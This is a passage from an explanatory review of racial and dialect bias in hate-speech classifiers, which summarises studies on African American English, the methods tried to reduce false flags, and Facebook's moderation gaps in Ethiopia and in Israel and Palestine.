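Even that 20% is misleading, because the classifier flagged almost every tweet that contained the n-word form, whoever wrote it. It labelled 58% of the black-aligned tweets with the word as hate speech and 42% as offensive, compared with about 65% and 35% of the white-aligned ones, so black-aligned tweets got the milder label slightly more often. The Founta classifier also flagged nearly all tweets with the n-word form or "bitch". It labelled black-aligned tweets with "bitch" as hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, perhaps because more of them also contained the n-word form, which it nearly always labelled as hateful.

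Some gaps persisted when the keyword alone did not determine the classifier's prediction. Among tweets with the n-word form, the Waseem and Hovy classifier predicted sexism for 14.7% of black-aligned tweets and 10.0% of white-aligned ones. Other words that the team did not hold constant may also explain this gap.

The second experiment suggests that vocabulary causes much of the gap, but it does not show that the gap is harmless. A classifier can treat a word identically for everybody and still be unfair. If one group mostly uses the word to mean "friend" and the classifier treats it as abuse, most of the mistakes will be on that group's posts.

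A later experiment also points to vocabulary. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words, such as "butt" for "ass". A newer type of classifier trained on the 2017 data labelled 96% of the original tweets as offensive and 64% of the edited ones. Poor editing may explain some of the remaining offensive labels, because in a check of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the effect, but its size depended on how they replaced the words.

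Grammar seemed to matter much less. Harris and colleagues found that the classifier labelled 27.9% of tweets with grammatical markers such as habitual "be" as offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the AAE tweets. They did not compare these tweets with standard English versions of the same sentences, so they could have missed a small effect of grammar.

### Labels and false flags

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked at the labels as well as the classifiers. They used the 2017 Davidson dataset and a slightly larger version of the Founta one, scored each tweet for AAE with the 2016 model, and calculated how the score correlated with each label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

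| Label | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|
| Davidson 2017: hate speech | -0.057 |
| Davidson 2017: offensive | 0.420 |
| Davidson 2017: neither | -0.414 |
| Founta: hateful | 0.141 |
| Founta: abusive | 0.355 |
| Founta: none of the other labels | -0.307 |

These correlations could be partly circular. If the n-word form raises a tweet's AAE score and also prompts labellers to call it abusive, the two will correlate whatever the rest of the tweet is like. Sap and colleagues checked this by removing all tweets that contained a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where removing tweets with the n-word form lowered the correlation from 0.141 to 0.047.

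The team next trained a small neural network on each dataset and counted its mistakes on tweets that it had not seen.

| Wrong prediction | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017: "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson 2017: "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson 2017: "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta: "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |

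Each percentage is a share of the tweets that did not have the label in question. The tweets "not labelled offensive" include some that the workers had labelled as hate speech. The 46.3% therefore includes hate speech that the network classified as offensive, a less severe label, so it is not quite a false-flagging rate. The network also predicted "neither" for 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that the workers had labelled as hateful or offensive, but for only 1.1% of such AAE tweets.

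Sap and colleagues also applied the networks to 5.4 million tweets from the survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, whose participants had stated their race. The network trained on the 2017 data gave tweets by African Americans an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, against 13.5% for tweets by white users. In the 2016 collection by Blodgett and colleagues, where the team compared tweets by inferred dialect instead, the averages were 38.7% for AAE tweets and 18.5% for white-aligned ones. The gap is narrower by race, as expected if dialect is the cause, since many African Americans tweet in standard English some or all of the time. In the survey data, a tweet's AAE score had a correlation of only 0.21 with its author being African American. However, the two collections may also differ in other ways.

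The paper's best-known examples come from Google's Perspective API. The team tested it on pairs of phrases that the linguist Arthur Spears had described as equivalent and harmless to AAE speakers. "I saw him yesterday" scored 0.06, while "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 0.95. "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07, while an equivalent greeting with a form of the n-word scored 0.90. A platform using any likely threshold would act on the second phrase in each pair but not the first.

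Two pairs with a strong word in each cannot show how often this happens. Perspective's toxicity scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE in the two labelled datasets, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from the 2016 collection. The labelled datasets have far more profanity and slurs than ordinary Twitter, so they exaggerate how strongly dialect and toxicity scores are correlated in daily use.

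### Telling labellers the dialect

To test whether labellers misjudge AAE because they lack context, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They selected 1,351 tweets across dialects, labels and both datasets, and collected five ratings of each tweet in each of three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its inferred dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

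| Mean rating of AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offensive to the worker | 0.33 | No significant change | 0.25 |

Workers said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of answers when they were not shown its dialect, and in 33.1% when they were. This is direct evidence that labels depend on what labellers know about the speaker. The workers who labelled the original datasets did not have this information.

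The experiment changed more than one thing, though. The instructions in both of the other conditions also told workers that certain words, including the n-word form, are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples of harmless tweets. Some workers may have rated tweets as less offensive because the instructions strongly implied that they should. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The team did not ask AAE speakers to rate the same tweets, so it is unclear how many of the lower ratings were more accurate. It also reported no ratings for white-aligned tweets, which would have shown whether the extra instructions made workers more lenient toward all tweets.

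### How much of the gap is error

The 46.3% figure rests on very few tweets. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) counted a tweet as AAE if its AAE score was at least 0.6. In the 2017 dataset, workers had labelled 98% of those tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 80% of the standard English ones. The test set had 502 AAE tweets, of which only about 13 were harmless. One standard classifier flagged 31% of these, or about four tweets, and 11% of the harmless standard English ones. When they raised the cut-off to 0.8, the false-flagging rate for AAE fell to zero, perhaps because hardly any harmless AAE tweets were left to flag.

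Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran into the same shortage while testing a way to reduce the bias. They followed the data split and network design that Sap and colleagues had used and found only 49 harmless AAE tweets in the test set. Their network wrongly labeled 38.3% of these tweets "offensive", compared with the 46.3% Sap and colleagues had reported, possibly because they chose the version with the fewest false flags during development. If the 46.3% had come from those 49 tweets alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 60%, still far above the 9.0% for white-aligned tweets.

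The Founta data give a more reliable comparison because more of their AAE tweets are harmless. Xia and colleagues found that workers had labelled 71% of the AAE tweets in the test set as toxic, compared with 97% in the 2017 data. In the original study, the rate of wrong "abusive" predictions was 26.0% for AAE and 4.5% for the comparison group. Xia and colleagues' rerun found a rate of 20.9% for AAE. Both datasets show a gap in the same direction, though its size is uncertain.

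It is harder to determine whether AAE tweets are more often offensive to begin with. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and said that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The comparisons of unlabelled tweets depend on this assumption. If AAE speakers swear more on Twitter, a classifier that flags swearing will flag their tweets more often without making more mistakes by its own standard.

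False-flagging rates do not require that assumption, because they only count tweets that labellers judged harmless. But they do depend on how accurate those judgments were. If labellers were too harsh on AAE, they called some harmless tweets toxic, and flags on those tweets count as correct. The true false-flagging rate for AAE would then probably be higher than the measured one.

There is some evidence that labellers misjudged AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues reread 17 AAE tweets on which their classifier had disagreed with the labels, and judged that the labellers were wrong about six. Five of the six were harmless tweets labelled toxic, including one about growing up on cottage cheese in the ghetto. The sample is tiny and includes only disagreements, so it cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate of the labels.

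The evidence that AAE is flagged more often is much stronger for offensive language than for hate speech. In the 2017 data, workers labelled 4% of AAE tweets and 6% of standard English tweets as hate speech, according to Halevy and colleagues. The workers could label profanity as "offensive" instead, and they were instructed not to judge a tweet by single words. The network that Sap and colleagues trained on this data wrongly labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech more often than black-aligned ones. In the Founta data, AAE tweets were labelled "hateful" more often, but much of that correlation came from a form of the n-word. The simple classifiers in the Davidson study also predicted hate more often for ordinary black-aligned tweets. A platform that removes only hate speech would therefore probably penalize AAE less than one that also hides offensive language, unless its detector treats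 reclaimed slurs as hate.

The finding has held up with other tools and kinds of text. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six toxicity and sentiment tools on tweets, YouTube data and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias against AAE expressions after controls for grammar, types of words and overall meaning.

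None of the 2019 results shows how many AAE posts a social media company wrongly removed. The 46% came from a network that the researchers had trained themselves on public data. A news item by the Allen School (2019), the computer science school at the University of Washington where several of the researchers worked, incorrectly attributed the figure to "a machine learning tool used by Twitter". Perspective was the only outside service they tested, and Twitter did not disclose how its own detector worked.

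## Attempts to remove the dialect bias, 2020 to 2022

After the 2019 findings, researchers tried to stop classifiers from flagging harmless posts in African American English (AAE). They trained classifiers to ignore dialect, filtered the training data, corrected its labels, and passed AAE posts to a separate classifier. The more successful attempts lowered the false-flagging rate for AAE by a few percentage points. Most studies did not report whether their classifiers also missed more abuse written in AAE.

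AAE speakers also need protection from abuse. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people face harassment from both inside and outside the Black community. They argue that large numbers of false flags can hide the real cases. A classifier that is more lenient towards AAE would produce fewer false flags, but it could also miss real harassment.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

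Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn opposing tasks. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, which a classifier uses to predict whether the tweet is toxic. A second network, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in AAE.

The team first trained the encoder and classifier in the usual way. They then alternated between two steps. In one, they trained the adversary to recover the dialect. In the other, they adjusted the encoder and classifier to minimize this sum:

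0.05 × (error in predicting toxicity) + 0.95 × (distance of the adversary's prediction from 50%)

If training reaches the point where the adversary always outputs 50%, the adversary does no better than chance. The numbers then no longer contain information about the dialect, so the classifier cannot base its decision on the dialect.

The team trained one system on the Founta data and another on the 2017 Davidson data. Besides the labelled test tweets, they used 20,000 AAE tweets from the 2016 collection and assumed all of them were harmless. The table gives the share of AAE tweets that each system wrongly labelled abusive or offensive.

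| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 2016 collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson 2017 | Davidson 2017 | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson 2017 | 2016 collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with the Founta data but failed with the 2017 data. Xia and colleagues attributed the failure to the shortage of harmless AAE tweets in the 2017 test set, where the increase amounts to about two tweets. But the method also failed on the 20,000 other tweets, which suggests a problem with the training data. If harmless AAE tweets were as scarce in the training data as in the test set, the system had almost none to learn from.

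Even with the Founta data, the encoder kept some information about dialect. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 percentage points, and with further training the classifier's own accuracy dropped sharply. Some of the words that identify AAE are also common in tweets labelled abusive, so the system cannot discard the information about dialect without losing some of the information about abuse.

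Xia and colleagues did not report a miss rate for AAE. Overall accuracy on the Founta data fell only from 81.2% to 80.3%, but few of the test tweets were in AAE, so the system could have missed much more abuse in AAE with little effect on overall accuracy.

### Filtering and relabelling the training data

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several remedies on the Founta data, with the "hateful" and "abusive" labels merged into "toxic". In one remedy, a form of debiased training, they trained the main classifier together with a simple one that received only the tweet's dialect probabilities. The simple classifier accounted for whatever dialect alone could predict, which encouraged the main one to learn from other features. They discarded the simple classifier after training.

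They also tried filters that keep a third of the training tweets. One, AFLite, removes tweets that very simple classifiers label correctly, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from them. Another, DataMaps, tracks how confident a classifier is in each tweet's label during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard ones.

The last remedy changed the labels in the training data. Zhou and colleagues assumed that an AAE tweet and its translation into white-aligned English should have the same label. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, four example translations and used it to translate the AAE tweets. If labellers had called a tweet toxic but a classifier classified its translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label to harmless. One such tweet complained about people who are bad at texting and ended "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass". GPT-3's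 version ended "forget about you". They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets originally labelled toxic.

The last two columns of the table come from a separate test on 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race in the survey by Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar. These tweets had no toxicity labels.

| Method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by African Americans flagged | All tweets by white users flagged |
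|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Easy third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Relabelling worked best, although on harmless AAE tweets it beat training on the hard third by only one percentage point. The two methods differed more clearly in the comparison by race. Training on the hard third reduced flags for both groups, but more steeply for white users, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling lowered the ratio from 1.74 to 1.53.

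Automatic debiasing probably helped less because it does not correct wrong labels. If a labeller called a friendly greeting toxic, a filter can only keep or drop the tweet. The classifier trained on the hard third made more false flags than the one trained on the relabelled data, even though the correlation between AAE and toxic labels was lower in the hard third (0.29 against 0.35). A weaker correlation was therefore not enough, although the comparison is imperfect because the relabelled dataset was also three times as large.

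Relabelling may also have reduced protection, since it only changed labels from toxic to harmless. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%. If that rate held for all 954 changes, about 150 toxic tweets became training examples of harmless speech. Zhou and colleagues reported no miss rate for AAE, so the effect is unknown. They warned against using the method in practice because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and could add toxic language.

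Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) later experimented on the same data in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*. They trained one network to select words from each tweet and two others to judge from those words whether the tweet was toxic. One of these two also received the tweet's inferred dialect. If the dialect improved its predictions, the link between the selected words and toxicity must have varied by dialect. Training penalized such selections, so the first network learned to leave those words out.

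This lowered the false-flagging rate for AAE from 16.9% to 14.0%, a smaller drop than relabelling had achieved. It also lowered the F1 score on AAE tweets, which combines precision and recall, from 95.9 to 93.1. Fewer false flags alone would have raised F1, so the system must have missed more of the tweets labelled toxic. Chuang and colleagues did not report the miss rate, but their figures imply that it rose by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points.

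### A separate classifier for AAE

Halevy and colleagues measured both kinds of error directly. They built an ensemble, a system that combines several models. A general classifier checks every tweet, and the 2016 dialect model estimates whether each flagged tweet is in AAE. A specialist classifier then makes the final decision on flagged tweets identified as AAE. The team trained the specialist first on unlabelled AAE tweets and then on the AAE tweets in the labelled datasets.

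The specialist receives only tweets that the general classifier has flagged, so it can remove flags but not add them. The ensemble therefore never flags more harmless AAE tweets than the general classifier alone, but it misses at least as many abusive ones. The table compares the two systems on AAE tweets in two datasets and in two larger collections that the team made by merging datasets.

| Test data | False flags, general classifier | False flags, ensemble | Misses, general classifier | Misses, ensemble |
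|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017, toxic | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta, toxic | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Merged, toxic | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Merged, hate speech only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The ensemble missed only slightly more toxic language overall than the general classifier, but it missed many more hateful tweets in AAE. The test set had about 610 AAE tweets, of which labellers had called about 50 hateful. The ensemble removed around 15 false flags but missed about 13 more of the hateful tweets. The general classifier had missed hate at about the same rate in AAE as in standard English (53.4%). The ensemble missed 79.5% of hateful tweets in AAE, compared with 54.9% in standard English.

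Halevy and colleagues saw some of the extra misses as no loss, because leaving up a harmless tweet counts as a miss if labellers called it toxic. Of the ten AAE tweets that the ensemble missed in one run, they judged five mislabelled, two unclear and three truly toxic. These tweets were labelled toxic in the broad sense, so the check does not show how many of the additional hate speech misses were labelling errors.

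Two of the three toxic tweets attacked Black people. One told Haitians to kill themselves, and the other mocked Black television viewers in what looks like an imitation of dialect. The general classifier had flagged both, but the dialect model misclassified them as AAE and the specialist labeled them non-toxic. The specialist was trained on tweets in AAE, so its training data probably contained few examples of anti-Black abuse. In this design, racists who imitate AAE can benefit from leniency intended for Black users.

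### Words, topics or labellers

Researchers also disagreed about the cause of the bias, which affects the choice of remedy. The swear-word experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests that word choice is the cause. Besides the classifier trained on the 2017 data, they tested one trained on the Founta data. It labelled 27.9% of the original tweets hateful, but only 5.5% of the versions with milder words. The share it labelled abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%.

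For grammar, Harris and colleagues listed words and phrases typical of four features of AAE: auxiliary verbs such as "finna" (about to), markers such as habitual "be", words such as "ain't" before a verb, and constructions such as double negatives. The same classifier labelled 19.9% of 50,000 AAE tweets as abusive, compared with between 20.3% and 21.7% of tweets with each feature. Some of the listed phrases contained slurs or swear words, which may account for part of this small difference.

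Deleting swear words before training did not solve the problem. When Chuang and colleagues removed every word on a list of slurs, swear words and names of minority groups from both the training and test data, the false-flagging rate for AAE rose from 16.9% to 18.7%. This is compatible with the result from Harris and colleagues, who edited tweets for a classifier that had already learned to react to swear words. Chuang and colleagues trained a new classifier without the listed words, and it probably learned to rely on other words that were common in tweets labelled toxic.

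Subject matter may be one source of such words. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) grouped tweets by words that tend to occur together and found that certain topics were disproportionately associated with both predicted AAE and abuse labels. A classifier could therefore penalize AAE speakers for what they discuss as well as how they write.

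A classifier learns to treat a word or topic as toxic because labellers have called posts containing it toxic. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how labellers' beliefs affect these judgments in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five posts were in AAE, five expressed anti-Black views and five contained swear words, with no overlap between the groups. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

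People who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of -0.57. They rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09, but not significantly more offensive. Racist beliefs can account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts and less than 1% for the AAE posts.

The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling project, with six people from a pool of 173 participants rating each of 571 posts. Its AAE posts came from the Founta data and could contain swear words or reclaimed slurs. Conservative participants rated these posts as more offensive and more racist. People with stronger racist beliefs also tended to find them more offensive, though this result fell just short of statistical significance.

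Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how they rated AAE in either study. Hiring more Black labellers might therefore not be enough to correct the labels. However, the first study had only about 80 Black participants and the second had 35, so both could have missed a modest difference. The 2019 experiment in which researchers told workers a tweet's dialect suggests that instructions matter too.

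These results also suggest that false flags and missed abuse can sometimes be reduced together. Labellers with stronger racist beliefs were more lenient towards anti-Black posts and slightly harsher on AAE. Relying less on their judgments could reduce both errors, though the main benefit would probably be better detection of anti-Black abuse. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the ratings to test this.

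### A later method that reduced both errors

Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, did the reverse of adversarial training by teaching a network to recognize AAE as a side task. They hoped this would help it distinguish dialect from abuse. They used about 45,000 posts that people had labelled for offensiveness and four related qualities, such as whether the post targeted a group. They also trained a version on all five qualities without the dialect task.

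| Training | Harmless AAE posts flagged as offensive | Offensive AAE posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 8.2% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 6.2% |
| All five qualities | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| All five qualities and dialect | 35.3% | 6.5% |

All three alternatives reduced both errors, which changing the threshold alone could not have done. But the improvement was small and did not require the dialect task. The version trained on the five qualities alone had the fewest false flags, but it still flagged 33.1% of harmless AAE posts, compared with 18.1% of other harmless posts. The results cover offensive language in general, so they do not show that the method would avoid the ensemble's large rise in missed hate speech.

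### Whether correcting for dialect is profiling

All these methods depend on software that guesses a post's dialect. Garg and colleagues object that dialect can stand in for race, so a system that detects it may in effect sort users by race. They recommend getting dialect labels from people instead, or using measures of bias that do not need them.

One reply is that most methods infer dialect only while researchers train or test the classifier. Xia and colleagues do not need the adversary after training, and Spliethöver and colleagues do not use the dialect part of their network to classify new posts. A platform could run either classifier without estimating anyone's dialect. The objection applies much more strongly to the ensemble, which estimates the dialect of every post that the general classifier flags and treats posts in AAE differently.

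Defenders of the ensemble could answer that it sends posts in AAE to the specialist classifier and other posts to the general one, whatever the user's race. But its dialect estimates are often wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of AAE and other tweets, the dialect classifier that Spliethöver and colleagues built recognized 74% of the AAE tweets and wrongly marked 19% of the others as AAE. Only 2% of tweets in the full collection were in AAE, so at those rates the classifier would correctly identify about 15 of every 1,000 tweets as AAE and mislabel about 186 others. AAE may be more common among flagged posts, which would lower the ratio of wrong to correct AAE labels, but a platform would still apply different standards to many users because it misidentified their dialect.

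Dialect estimates are still useful, because without some way to identify AAE, researchers could not have discovered that classifiers flag it more often and could not check whether a remedy works. Labels from AAE speakers would allow more accurate checks on a sample of posts, without requiring a platform to infer the dialect of every user.

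## Ethiopia, Israel and Palestine, and Burmese advertisements, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020, Facebook had no classifiers that could detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia. A civil war began there five months later. During fighting in Israel and Palestine in 2021, Facebook had a classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew. It wrongly removed more posts per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, and left up more posts that broke its rules in Hebrew than in Arabic. In 2022, campaigners submitted advertisements in Burmese and Amharic that called for killings, and Facebook approved all of them.

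### Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya in the leaked documents

War broke out in Ethiopia in November 2020 between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that ran the northern region of Tigray. It lasted two years, and by one estimate as many as 600,000 civilians died. Tigrayans, whose main language is Tigrinya, make up about 7% of Ethiopia's population.

In 2021 former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal company documents to US authorities. *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia*, by Mackintosh for CNN, describes a spreadsheet that an employee shared in June 2020. The spreadsheet listed the countries most at risk of violence and the languages that Facebook's automated systems covered in each. Facebook had no classifier for hate speech or misinformation in Amharic or Oromo. The employee wrote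 of "significant gaps", especially in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

Two Facebook managers, Ndegwa and Smith (2021), wrote in *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* that the company had moved the country to its highest risk category two years earlier. But a classifier usually takes a year to build once a country becomes a priority, according to an internal note quoted in Platformer's *The tier list*. The note recommended building classifiers for places with continuing violence and using quicker tools elsewhere.

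The table adds details from Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), a report on Facebook's part in the war.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Facebook puts Ethiopia in its highest risk category | Ndegwa and Smith |
| June 2020 | No hate speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo | Mackintosh |
| November 2020 | War begins | Amnesty International |
| First half of 2021 | Both languages are on a priority list for automated systems | Amnesty International |
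| July 2021 | An Amharic classifier flags a post about the war | Amnesty International |
| November 2021 | Facebook says it can detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo | Ndegwa and Smith |

The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that Facebook still had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia in late 2021. The flagged post from July suggests that the claim was out of date, at least for Amharic. Even so, Facebook moderated hate speech without a classifier during the first months of the war.

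In its November 2021 statement, Facebook mentioned automated detection only in Amharic and Oromo. It had reviewers for Tigrinya and Somali, but they would probably have seen a hateful post in either language only if a user reported it. A Tigrinya classifier could have caught hate speech that Tigrinya speakers wrote about others, but it would have done little to protect Tigrayans from attacks written in Amharic.

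Such a classifier is also harder to build. An article in the AI Incident Database explains that some multilingual language models lack entire characters of the Tigrinya script. These models treat words outside their vocabulary as "unknown", so they may be unable to distinguish a slur from a greeting. The article does not establish whether Facebook's models had this problem.

### Few reviewers and few user reports

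Amnesty International found that Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, employed about 25 moderators for Ethiopian posts in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. Facebook said that fewer than 10% of Ethiopia's 117 million people used the platform. That is at most about 470,000 users per moderator, compared with 300,000 per Burmese-speaking reviewer in June 2018. Facebook may have had other reviewers elsewhere, but it would not tell CNN how many people reviewed posts in Ethiopian languages. In a 2021 internal assessment, the company rated its capacity to deal with violent and inciting posts in Ethiopia at zero out of three.

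The moderators had little influence over the rules they applied. One of them, whom Amnesty calls Taye, said Facebook's specialists in Ireland could take months to answer when his team reported new terms of abuse. Moderators who sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said managers pressed them to deal with each item in 50 to 55 seconds. Sama replied that it set no time limits or quotas.

The company's public figures looked much better. Ndegwa and Smith reported that Facebook and Instagram acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and that the company had found about 98% of them before any user reported them. Facebook had reported a rate of 63% for Myanmar in 2018.

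A rate of 98% means that users reported only about 1,800 items first, or 300 a month. In Myanmar the figure had been about 8,000 a month, from a user base perhaps one and a half times as large. Better software may explain part of the difference, but Ethiopians also had trouble reporting posts. According to another internal document from 2021, they were less likely to complete a report than users in any other at-risk country. The company blamed a lack of digital skills, but its reporting forms were also confusing and not always available in local languages. The proactive rate may therefore be high partly because some users did not complete their reports.

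### Posts about Tigrayans

Amnesty International concluded that posts inciting violence and discrimination against Tigrayans became widespread on Facebook during the war, and that Facebook's ranking system spread them further by favouring posts that drew reactions. In October 2021, for example, an activist with more than 120,000 followers wrote that the war was with "those you grew up with, with your neighbour". Users shared the post nearly 900 times before Facebook removed it.

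Much of the abuse used ordinary words. The prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had called TPLF leaders "daytime hyenas", and Taye said others then used the phrase for Tigrayans in general. "Junta" spread in the same way. A classifier trained on older posts would have had no examples of "junta" as an insult for an ethnic group, and a word list that included it would also have flagged news about military governments.

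It was often unclear whether a writer meant the TPLF or all Tigrayans. In July 2021 Abiy called the rebels "weeds" and a "cancer" in a post that was still online in October 2023. Most platforms do not define attacks on an armed group as hate speech, but Amnesty counts the post as incitement against Tigrayans because people used these words for Tigrayans generally, and because Abiy had implied weeks earlier that all Tigrayans supported the enemy.

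People who read Amharic also disagreed about the post that the Amharic classifier flagged in July 2021, which alleged that TPLF fighters had killed and raped people around the town of Raya Kobo with the help of Tigrayan civilians. A moderator removed it as hate speech, and a second moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta then decided that both had been wrong and restored the post. In December its Oversight Board concluded that the post broke a different rule, the one against inciting violence. The International Crisis Group notes that no algorithm or investment can fully solve problems such as checking facts quickly during such a conflict.

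People reported the Facebook posts targeting Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, before he was killed, so weak software had little to do with his death. On October 9 and 10, 2021, a page with 50,000 followers published his photo, named his neighbourhood, and accused him of corruption and of helping in a massacre. Commenters called him a "snake" and urged people to go to his house. His son Abrham reported the posts repeatedly from October 14. Local organizations that Meta had chosen as "trusted partners" also raised them through a special channel and in two video meetings, but Meta agreed only to monitor them. On November 3, gunmen followed the professor home and shot him. Eight days later, Facebook told Abrham that the posts had broken its rules.

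Meta therefore knew about the posts more than two weeks before the killing and left them up. Neighbours told the family that the gunmen had repeated the accusations from Facebook. This evidence is second-hand, but it links specific posts to a death more directly than almost any evidence from Myanmar in 2017.

Amnesty's wider conclusion, that Meta contributed to abuses against Tigrayans, is harder to test. Its researchers interviewed nine experts and six people who had suffered harm, and relied heavily on the leaked documents. They did not take a random sample of posts, so the report gives no miss rate. Amnesty is also an interested party in a Kenyan lawsuit against Meta, in which Abrham and an Amnesty staff member are petitioners.

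Meta told Amnesty that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the findings but could say little because of the lawsuit. It had written in an earlier letter that it could now review posts in four Ethiopian languages. The letter also said that in 2021 Meta had invested more in automated detection, hired more Ethiopians and simplified its reporting tools. A Facebook spokesperson told Mackintosh that the company cracked down on abuse abroad "with the same intensity" as in the United States.

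### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing Palestinian posts, while others complained about antisemitism and incitement. Meta hired BSR, the consultancy that had assessed Facebook in Myanmar, to review how Meta's policies and actions during the crisis had affected human rights. The review also responded to Meta's Oversight Board, which had recommended an independent check for bias in Arabic and Hebrew moderation. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) published the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

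BSR used internal data, individual cases and interviews. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. Meta left up more rule-breaking posts in Hebrew than in Arabic. Both errors occurred in both languages. Meta also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and missed incitement against them.

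One cause was that Meta had a classifier for "hostile speech" in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A classifier checks every post, so even a low error rate produces many wrong removals. Suppose people write 100,000 harmless posts in each language. If the Arabic classifier wrongly removes 2% of them, it removes 2,000. In Hebrew, moderators see only the posts that users report. If users report 1,000 harmless posts and moderators wrongly remove 10% of those, they take down only 100, even though their error rate is five times as high. But without a classifier, a hateful Hebrew post stays up if nobody reports it.

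Staff shortages made the problem worse. Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. Staff told BSR that on peak days cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number, and that there were too few reviewers in either language.

Much of the over-enforcement in Arabic came from Meta's ban on praising organizations it considers dangerous, including Hamas, rather than from a failure to recognize hate speech. The ban exists partly because of US law. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians were more likely than Israelis to break this rule when they discussed politics, and the penalties were severe. A word-list error led to more complaints. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using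 it to write about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

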